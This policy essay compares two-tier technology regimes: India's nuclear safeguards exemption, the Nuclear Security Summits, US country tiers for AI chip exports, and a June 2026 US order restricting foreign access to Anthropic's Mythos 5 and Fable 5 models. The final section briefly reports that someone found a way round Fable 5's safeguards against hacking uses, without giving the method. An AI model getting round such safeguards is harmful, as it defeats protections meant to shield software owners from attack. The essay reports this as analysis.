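India continued to place plants under safeguards after it received its exemption, including four reactors of its own design between 2017 and 2019. It had a practical reason to do so, because it may use imported uranium only in safeguarded reactors. The exemption names India but also sets a condition for every plant, and that condition has continued to give India a reason to accept safeguards long after the negotiations ended. Combining a list of countries with conditions of this kind may be a better design than using either alone.

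A list of named countries is easier to enforce than a set of criteria. An export official can check a destination against a list in seconds. Applying criteria takes expertise, and someone must decide when a state no longer meets them, which is hardest when the state is powerful. The suppliers would not agree in advance even on how to respond if India tested a bomb, which would be about as clear a breach as possible. An automatic penalty avoids that argument, and Japan obtained one by negotiating with India on its own.

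Being left off a list is insulting because the state learns that others do not trust it, often without learning why. Criteria are easier to accept, but only if they identify something the state can put right. India cannot meet the NPT's 1967 cut-off, and has resented it more than many states resent being left off a list.

The suppliers faced only three plausible candidates, so choosing criteria in effect meant choosing countries, and every government could see who would pass before it spoke. The problem should be smaller for a technology that dozens of states want, because a drafter can't easily foresee or control who will qualify. A useful test of whether criteria were written to fit one state is what that state would have to change to meet them. India would not have had to change anything to meet the criteria in Grossi's draft. If they had included signing the test-ban treaty, India would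 have had to do something it had refused to do since 1996.

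## The Nuclear Security Summits and the non-aligned states

President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010 to keep the ingredients of a nuclear bomb away from terrorists. Heads of government met four times in six years, and about 140 states were never invited. The summits did not deny those states any technology, so this is a milder case than the export rules, but the uninvited states had no say in the leaders' decisions about guarding nuclear material.

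The main obstacle for a terrorist group seeking a nuclear bomb is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. *Improving Nuclear Security* (Loukianova 2015) cites 16 confirmed cases between 1993 and 2013 in which people illegally possessed either material. In Prague in April 2009, Obama promised an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years. A year later he hosted 46 other governments in Washington.

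| Summit | States attending | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | A work plan and national pledges |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | Joint pledges; more attention to radioactive sources |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | A pledge by 35 states to follow IAEA security guidance |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | More than 50, without Russia | Action plans for five international bodies |

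Nothing the leaders agreed was legally binding. Each communiqué needed consensus, so governments made bolder promises separately. A government could make a promise about its own material or laws, which diplomats called a "house gift". From 2012, groups of governments also offered joint statements called "gift baskets". Cann, Davenport and Parker (2015), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*, found that 46 of the 53 states at The Hague signed at least one gift basket. They thought the prospect of another summit did much to make governments keep their promises.

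### What the pledges produced

The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that governments removed or diluted enough material for more than 150 nuclear weapons from over 50 facilities in 30 countries. South America no longer has any such material. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. The Nuclear Security Summit 2016's *About NSS* adds that 24 research reactors and isotope plants closed or switched to safer fuel, and that 328 border crossings, airports and seaports got radiation detectors.

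The summits also helped bring into force the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which obliges states to protect their nuclear plants and the material inside their borders. The amendment needed 102 ratifications and reached that number in 2016, according to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016). More than 80 of them came after 2009, according to a White House fact sheet kept by the American Presidency Project. That is roughly twice the yearly rate of the amendment's first four years.

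At the last summit, Obama said that governments had carried out three-quarters of their roughly 260 national commitments, according to the White House (2016). Cann (2012) had found in *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* that about 80 percent of the first summit's pledges were complete. These rates overstate what the summits achieved, because governments set their own targets and some promised things they had already done. Britain, for example, got credit for a treaty it had ratified seven months before the first summit.

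The removals had also begun before the summits. By Loukianova's count, 16 countries and Taiwan gave up all their weapons-usable material between 1992 and 2009, about one a year. Cann and colleagues count another 12 that gave up their highly enriched uranium in the first five years of the summits. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the summits sped up the removals.

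### What the non-aligned states objected to

The Non-Aligned Movement took no collective position on the first summit. Nayan (2012), in *The Non-Aligned Movement and Nuclear Security*, writes that its members had thought nuclear terrorism a remote danger and suspected the issue was being used to interfere with developing countries' nuclear programmes. As late as 2016, the Carnegie Endowment found that many people outside the West saw nuclear terrorism as a worry for countries that expected to be targets. The clearest objections come from individual governments and from later statements by the movement and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

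Only 17 of the Non-Aligned Movement's roughly 120 members attended the 2010 summit in Washington. The absent states had not helped to write the summit's work plan, but that September delegates to the IAEA's General Conference were told that these states were welcome to help carry it out (IAEA 2010). A year later Iran, which the United States had not invited to the summit, along with North Korea, told the conference that it expected future summits to invite every member of the agency, according to the IAEA's record. South Korea, the next host, promised a transparent summit and added six states, but not Iran.

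The guest list was short because terrorists can steal weapons-usable material only from states that have it, as most of the guests did. A commentary in This Is Africa protested that over 30 African countries have uranium deposits, but nobody can make a bomb from uranium ore without enriching it first. The list became harder to defend in 2012, when the Seoul summit gave more attention to radioactive sources. Every country has these in its hospitals and factories, and terrorists could use them in a "dirty bomb" that spreads contamination.

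The objectors also complained that the summits paid too little attention to military material. More than 85 percent of the world's weapons-usable material is in military stocks. The Government of Brazil's *National Statement* (2016) points out that these stocks are under no international oversight. The 2010 communiqué affirmed that states must secure all their material, including material in weapons, but most of the practical pledges concerned civilian stocks. The Dutch hosts tried to draw more attention to military material in 2014, without concrete results, and NTI found no new steps in 2016.

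The 85 percent figure overstates how much of the risk is military, because a bomb takes only tens of kilograms of material and a research reactor on a university campus may be much easier to rob than a missile base. But military security also fails, as it did in July 2012 when a nun and several other peace activists broke through the fence at Y-12, a heavily guarded American plant that stores uranium for weapons. The Lowy Institute's *Ten years after nuclear security summits what now* (2026), by Sitara Noor, argues that leaving military stocks aside kept the talks practical. That is probably right, but the exclusion also meant that the states with the most dangerous material faced fewer questions about it than other states did about theirs.

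Non-aligned states also feared that security duties would become a condition for civilian nuclear power. In a statement on the IAEA's next security plan, the Group of 77 (2025) insisted that security considerations "should not hamper" peaceful nuclear cooperation. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), given at the NPT conference that May, warns against using security as "a pretext or leverage" to restrict such cooperation. The leaders at The Hague had conceded this in principle in the Nuclear Security Summit (2014) communiqué, which promised that security measures "will not hamper" states' rights to nuclear energy.

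There is no sign that any supplier refused to sell a reactor because the buyer had not made a summit pledge. But the fear that this could happen was reasonable, because in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had made the voluntary Additional Protocol one of its conditions for buying enrichment technology.

The fourth objection was that the summits bypassed the IAEA, where nearly every state has a seat. The Non-Aligned Movement wants any multilateral rules on nuclear security to come from the agency. South Africa also preferred a larger role for the IAEA in 2014, according to Polity's *Africa and the geopolitics of global nuclear security governance* (2014). The dispute was over who should set the agency's tasks. The summits did not try to replace it, and the Hague communiqué stressed its central role, as Rauf notes in *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*.

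### "In Larger Security"

At the 2014 summit in The Hague, Brazil led a joint statement called "In Larger Security". Its 15 signatories were Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa, Ukraine and Vietnam. Nine of them belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, in which Brazil was only an observer.

The statement called for protection of all nuclear material, including military stocks. It asked the nuclear-weapon states to report regularly on the security of their arsenals and proposed a mechanism for sharing this information. These requests were much more modest than Brazil's demand for progress on disarmament before it accepts new inspections, since the nuclear powers could have agreed to them without scrapping any warheads.

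None of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states signed the joint statement, although Contreras (2014), in *Nuclear Security Summit Joint Commitments*, found that the United States signed nearly every other one. India and Pakistan, which belong to the Non-Aligned Movement but have nuclear weapons, did not sign either. India signed no joint statements at all that year, so its absence is little evidence of its view of this one.

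Cann and colleagues found that joint statements worked best when they set a clear task and a way to report on it. "In Larger Security" mostly set tasks for governments that had not signed it. Its supporters repeated the call at the IAEA that September, but no reporting mechanism followed.

Sixteen states issued a sequel in 2016, and Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it. Nigeria and Thailand had joined the group, and Ukraine had dropped out. In the sequel, the states argued that nuclear security "cannot be strengthened" by working only on civilian material. That goes too far, because Ukraine had strengthened it by giving up its civilian uranium.

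The same governments also made their own pledges. Chile had shipped out all its highly enriched uranium by the first summit. Indonesia led a joint statement that offered states a model law on nuclear security, and nine of the 15 governments behind "In Larger Security" signed the statement. Brazil's foreign ministry said the country took part in the summits because it agreed that nuclear material needed the safest possible protection.

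The 2014 pledge to follow IAEA guidance was more demanding because it included regular reviews by foreign experts. Of the six African states at the summit, Algeria and Morocco signed, while Egypt, Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa did not. Russia, China and India did not sign at The Hague either, so the nuclear-armed states were divided too. China, India and Jordan joined in 2016.

Suspicious governments could take part in the Nuclear Security Summits more easily than in the Additional Protocol, because at the summits each government chose what to promise. Nobody knows whether the uninvited states would have been as willing to take part.

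### Russia's boycott and the move to the IAEA

Russia, which has the world's largest stock of nuclear material, was the only participant in the 2014 summit to boycott preparations for the next one. *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* (Reif and Horner, 2014) quotes a statement in which the Russian foreign ministry objected to "working groups formed arbitrarily and with limited membership", which were drafting guidelines for the IAEA and other bodies. The ministry also complained that the United States wanted a "central and privileged role" without having ratified the physical protection amendment, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 43*.

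Russia had attended three summits before it made these complaints. By then it had seized Crimea and was already winding down nuclear security work with the United States. The United States ratified the amendment in 2015 and Russia still stayed away, so its complaint about privilege was probably not the main reason for its absence. Its complaint about procedure had merit. Several governments had objected to the planning process, and the 2016 summit adopted plans for the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two smaller groups. Under the final communiqué, published by the White House (2016), participants were to carry out these plans voluntarily.

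The IAEA then became the main forum. In December 2016 its members agreed on a declaration that both the United States and Russia had helped negotiate, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016). By then the agency had trained more than 10,000 law enforcement officials to stop nuclear smuggling.

The IAEA's May 2024 conference in Vienna drew over 130 states, but it ended without a declaration after Iran objected to the draft, a first for the agency's four such conferences (Davenport, *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA*, 2024). Australia and Kazakhstan, which had led the negotiations, issued the draft as their own statement instead. They said they had been "so very close" to consensus (Australian Embassy in Vienna, *Agenda Item 5*, 2024).

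The IAEA's *Communication dated 23 July 2024 received from the Co-Chairs* (2024) shows that 76 states had endorsed it by July. They included Brazil, India and China, but not Russia, Egypt, South Africa or Indonesia.

The text included much of what the objectors had wanted from the summits. It calls progress on disarmament "critically needed" and asks states to secure their uranium and plutonium "in any application", which includes weapons. Nine of the 15 states behind "In Larger Security" endorsed the text. But it sets no deadline for securing or removing any material.

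In its 2025 statement, the Group of 77 wanted member states to direct the IAEA's security work, but it also wanted voluntary contributions to remain the only source of funding for that work, partly to protect the budget for promoting nuclear technology. These aims conflict because a programme funded by donations depends on what the donors will pay for. Noor adds that relying on donations makes the work uncertain.

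Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build in factories, have revived the fear of new conditions. The Group of 77 is wary of having safety, security and safeguards designed into them together. In May 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement warned that the reactors must not create "new benchmarks" that put developing countries at a disadvantage. This is a more serious worry than the summit pledges, which governments could decline, because a government cannot easily refuse a feature built into the reactor it is buying.

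Wars have also changed what governments want from nuclear security. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025) reports disputes over Ukraine and Iran at the IAEA's 2025 General Conference, where Iran, Russia and China withdrew a draft resolution under American pressure. The Non-Aligned Movement now calls for a binding ban on attacks on peaceful nuclear sites, and the danger of such attacks comes mainly from other states' armed forces.

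### A small group or a universal body

The small group did better at tasks its members could carry out themselves. Ukraine could give up its uranium without the agreement of 190 governments, and a leader who had to meet the other leaders again in two years had a reason to act quickly. The IAEA moves much more slowly. According to Noor, a review of four of its main security publications began in 2019, and its guidance committee approved their revision only at the end of 2024.

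A universal body does not guarantee agreement either, as Iran's objection showed. Still, 76 states endorsed the 2024 text, many more than attended any of the summits.

The summits were less successful at drawing in outsiders. The Hague pledge on IAEA guidance was open to all the agency's members, but a year later no new country had joined. The three that joined in 2016 had all attended the summits. Many of the countries outside the summits had little nuclear material to guard, but they had also had no part in writing the text.

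A small group is a good place for governments to make promises about their own material, but the IAEA is a better place to make rules for everyone, even if that takes years. The summits mostly kept to this division, which helps explain why few states refused to cooperate despite the complaints. They departed from it when they began drafting plans for the agency. The eight nuclear-armed states that attended could also have agreed, without any outsider's consent, to report on how they guard their military stocks, but they did not do so at any of the four summits.

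## Country tiers in controls on AI chips, 2025–2026

The United States writes its controls on AI chips alone, without a treaty or a supplier group, so other governments cannot choose their own commitments as they did at the Nuclear Security Summits. In January 2025 it named the partners it trusted to buy chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. In November 2026 it dropped the caps and named five countries it considers likely routes for smuggling chips to China.

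### Why the United States controls chips

A company that trains a frontier AI model may run tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it needs many more to serve the model to users. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. US export law covers the chips made in Taiwan because it also applies to foreign products made with American technology. Chips are easier to control than software, which people can copy and send abroad over the internet.

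The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It argues that their computing power could help an adversary develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. But banks and hospitals use the same chips, so officials cannot tell from the chips themselves what they will be used for, a problem they also faced with rocket engines. Chips are harder to judge in one respect, because a data centre can switch from a harmless customer to a dangerous one in an afternoon without moving any hardware.

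### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with looser or stricter terms depending on the buyer's country.

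| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and ten EU members | No cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 together |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others, plus Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

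Total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. India's cap of 790 million TPP was therefore equivalent to about 49,900 H100s over three years.

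In early 2025 that was a useful number of chips. If India had put them all in one place and used them at 40 percent of their top speed, it could have done 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for an advanced model, in about a month. But one American company, xAI, already had about twice as many chips in a single data centre in Memphis. The cap also allowed fewer chips of each new generation. Nvidia's B200, which was replacing the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, so India could have imported only about 22,000 of them.

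India's government had just arranged for its national AI programme to use about 14,400 H100s and similar chips, which would have used almost 30 percent of the allowance if they had all counted. Some would not have counted, because each buyer in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year outside the allowance. This exception carried its own certification and notification duties, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

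Every middle-tier country had the same cap, whatever its size. Malta could have bought one H100 for about every 11 people, and India one for every 29,000. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

### Approved operators and model weights

The caps applied to ordinary buyers, but companies that ran data centres could apply for approval to import chips without a separate licence for each sale. JD Supra distinguishes two kinds of approval.

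Companies from top-tier countries could become "universal" validated end users and build in most of the world. They could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and no more than a quarter outside the top tier. Companies from middle-tier countries could become "national" validated end users, which needed separate approval for each country. Each could have built up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.

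A single Indian company that met the American security standards could have held more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed to all of India's ordinary buyers combined. News reports that India could have only 50,000 chips were wrong. India's limit would have depended on how many of its companies the United States approved.

The rule also controlled model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Exporting the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the top tier. The control did not apply to weights published for anyone to download. It was the first American export control on AI models themselves, and it used the same list of trusted countries as the chip controls.

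### Objections from Europe and from industry

The top tier included ten EU members and left out the other 17. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, also protested.

The European Commission objected to the difference in status, but it also had a good practical argument. Goods move freely inside the EU, so a German company could have trucked chips to Poland without going through customs, and the United States would have had to police a border where the EU had abolished customs checks. The rule also fitted badly with its stated aim. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade law summary, the bureau wanted destinations "willing to abide by" security measures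 to receive the best American technology. Poland was willing, but the rule set no test that it could pass to join the top tier.

Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in February 2025 that the caps would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers. He wanted to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centres. Both companies stood to lose sales. The warning about China was weak in the short run. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China.

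Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and buys chips but does not sell them, supported the rule, although others in the industry opposed it. It wanted to reduce the limit on orders exempt from the cap. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres qualify for more chips through agreements between governments.

### No enforcement, and then bilateral deals

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and American partners. In its announcement, the bureau said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". No nuclear power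 has ever conceded as much about the NPT, though the bureau was criticising a previous president's policy, which is easy for a government to do.

The Trump administration replaced the caps with negotiated deals. In Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, President Trump announced a giant AI campus, for which the United Arab Emirates would reportedly get up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Even by a cautious estimate, each company's allowance was more than one and a half times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a whole country.

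The department attached security and reporting conditions to the sales. But both Gulf governments had also promised very large investments in the United States, and few middle-tier states could promise as much. A state's terms depended heavily on what it could offer the United States, as with India's nuclear exemption in 2008.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also replaced the presumption of denial for exports of some chips to China with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that sales to China will not take factory capacity from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The supply conditions protect American buyers and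 do nothing to stop misuse in China, which makes it harder to defend the controls as purely a matter of security.

Chinese companies still faced restrictions on buying chips abroad after the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains the bureau's May 2026 guidance. Sellers still needed a licence to supply any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going, because that requirement predated the rule. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

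### The rule of November 2026

For years, the United States had not applied its export controls to rented computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent the use of chips in Malaysia that it was barred from buying.

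The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely closes this gap. Sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, which includes China. The test works in these steps:

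1. Add up the TPP that a data centre provides to such companies. Morrison Foerster's briefing adds that data centres which share work over a network count as one.
2. If the total exceeds 12 million TPP, the seller needs a licence, and the bureau reviews each application case by case.
3. If the data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator must get the licence.
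4. Leave out commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

A data centre already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face possible limits on future exports.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would take more than five years to do 10^26 operations, so the rule will cover many customers who are far from able to train a frontier model. However, the low threshold makes evasion harder. A Chinese company could stay under it by renting 700 chips at each of 50 unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

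The second main part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting duties. Under this exemption, Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need.

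The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries. One of those groups, drawn up for missile technology, includes Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. India, the most populous country under the 2025 caps, is in none of these groups and is not among the five named countries, so exports to India no longer need a licence because of their destination. Before the weight control was removed, a separate US order of June 2026 had dealt with foreign access to certain models.

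### How Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil responded

Singapore was already under suspicion because of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based there that is accused of buying Nvidia chips and sending them to China. In its first statement, the government stressed the rule of law and promised not to condone companies that use Singapore to break other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI hardware (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

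Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) also reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, which explains some of the suspicion. Wong said most of the chips sold to Singapore go straight from the factory to other countries. Regional sales offices commonly work this way, so the gap is poor evidence of smuggling, although this arrangement does make the chips harder to trace.

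Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to follow the American rule. He also asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had done so (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026)).

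Two weeks later Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies that bring Nvidia's advanced chips into Malaysia. *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he wanted the list to prevent onward shipments to other countries. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told parliament the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers and asked how Washington expected them to enforce its controls. The bureau has threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and a lower status in its export rules, but it would have little basis for accusing Malaysia of this if it withheld the names Malaysia needs.

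Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described a different condition to parliament on the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may go only to the United States, but refused any ban on Chinese or other companies investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The November rule is mainly about chips going into Malaysia, so he may have been thinking of the wider trade negotiations. He defended the concession by saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

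Brazil's government was still assessing the rule the day after its release, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) notes that the rule is not a general embargo but could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that Brazil has encouraged with tax breaks.

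Neither Wong nor Anwar called the rule discriminatory in these remarks, although it treats their companies worse than American ones. India's parliament spent an hour condemning the sanctions on its space agency in 1992, but India had much less to lose. Malaysia's data centres depend on chips that only a few companies can supply, and the country could not design its own replacements within twenty years. The mild tone shows that both governments want to keep buying, but it is little evidence of whether they think the rule is fair. The remarks also came in the rule's first two weeks, and governments often complain later, once companies are refused licences.

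### Can a named country get off the list?

Both rules combine country lists with conditions.

| Provision | Countries it names | Conditions it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, 2025 | The United States and 18 partners | None that would promote another country |
| Caps, 2025 | All middle-tier countries, with equal caps | An agreement with Washington doubles the cap |
| Approved operators, 2025 | Wider approval for companies from the top tier only | Security standards and limits on location |
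| Licences for five countries, 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | None for the country, though buyers can apply for licences |
| Exclusion from those licences, 2026 | The United States, as the company's home | Reporting by the exporter |
| Data-centre test, 2026 | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, as the customer's home | The same 12 million TPP threshold for data centres everywhere |

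For host countries, the data-centre test comes closest to a neutral rule. It applies in Germany as well as in Malaysia, and an operator can comply by limiting how much computing power it rents to Chinese companies. But the test openly discriminates against those companies, which could avoid it only by changing owners and moving their headquarters to another country.

The licence requirement for the five countries is much closer to a plain country list. The bureau cites the risk of diversion as the reason for it, but its summary of the rule includes no measure of that risk. According to the summary, the commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, but there is no explanation there of how a country is removed. A Brazilian company cannot qualify for the American exclusion by guarding its chips better than an American competitor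 does.

Good conduct has not kept countries off the list so far. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, and that June the government let American officials inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents. Singapore's home affairs ministry complains that the US Justice Department and FBI gave its investigators little help in return. In July 2025, Malaysia began to require a permit for anyone sending American AI chips onward. Washington still named both countries. It may have judged that chips were still getting past their controls, which would be a legitimate reason, but it has published no standard, so neither government can tell how far short it fell.

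Singapore has the best chance of being removed. On 17 November Teo met Kessler, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access. Kessler may not be able to settle the matter alone, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The title uses the administration's official name for AI. If the talks lead to a public standard, such as the share of imported chips that inspectors can find on a visit, Malaysia and Brazil could try to meet it too, whereas a private arrangement would help only Singapore. The rule is still interim, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

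## Restricted frontier AI models in 2026 and the US order against foreign users

Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model or serve it to many customers. But before 2026 the United States had not used export law to stop foreigners from using a finished model, and it never enforced the control on model weights it announced in January 2025. In 2026 Anthropic, the US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry each restricted the models themselves or proposed to.

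### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company judged it too dangerous to release publicly. The company gave the model to about forty organisations, nearly all American, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything as capable. Indian organisations gained access later.

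The company made this decision about its own product, and no treaty or export rule required it. But the reasoning, that a technology is safer with fewer holders, was familiar from two-tier regimes. Organisations outside the group also benefited, because when an American company fixes an operating system, its customers in Mumbai get the fix too. But a bank in Mumbai also runs software written only for itself, which an American software company has no reason to check.

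In June Anthropic released two more models, Claude Mythos 5 for selected users and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 is built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep users away from its hacking abilities (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test those safeguards before release.

### The order of 12 June

On the evening of Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The department was concerned about national security after someone reported a way round Fable's safeguards.

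The order also applied inside the United States. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same American office. Some of Anthropic's own staff therefore lost access to models they may have helped to build. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

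On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the order, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use that model, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the order entirely on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

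Anthropic promised at the same time to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards. None of the commitments Bove reports gives a foreign government a role in the testing, although foreigners were the only people the order had named.

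### Why lawyers called it novel

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter in a day, while a published rule takes months. It had sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 to stop the company selling its best chips to China without a licence, and followed with a general rule that October.

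Law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act mentions letters to individual companies as one form of interim control, but only for technologies that the government has identified through a review with public comment. The other is a regulation on military intelligence that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

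It is not clear that export law covers AI models. The law applies to goods, software and technology, and it defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A centrifuge blueprint qualifies, for example, because someone could use it to build a centrifuge. The department did not identify any item that Fable 5 was needed to develop, produce or use. In 2025 it had avoided this problem by controlling model weights, which are a file that someone can copy and carry away.

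The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. A Fable 5 customer sends text to a data centre and gets text back, but never receives a copy of the model. Treating this as an export contradicted the department's opinions on remote access, which companies had relied on since 2009. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

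The order was also much broader than its stated reason, which was the risk from Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The letter covered every foreign person in every country, whatever they wanted the model for. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent". The department could correctly answer that a Russian intelligence officer can easily open an account with a British address. But nuclear and missile suppliers also worry that buyers will pass goods on, and they usually ask the buyer's government for assurances instead of refusing every buyer.

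Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down, arguing in part that it exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The department withdrew the order while the case was pending, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to undo. The withdrawal did not settle whether the department may issue a similar order again. Greenberg Traurig, a second law firm, advised AI developers and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

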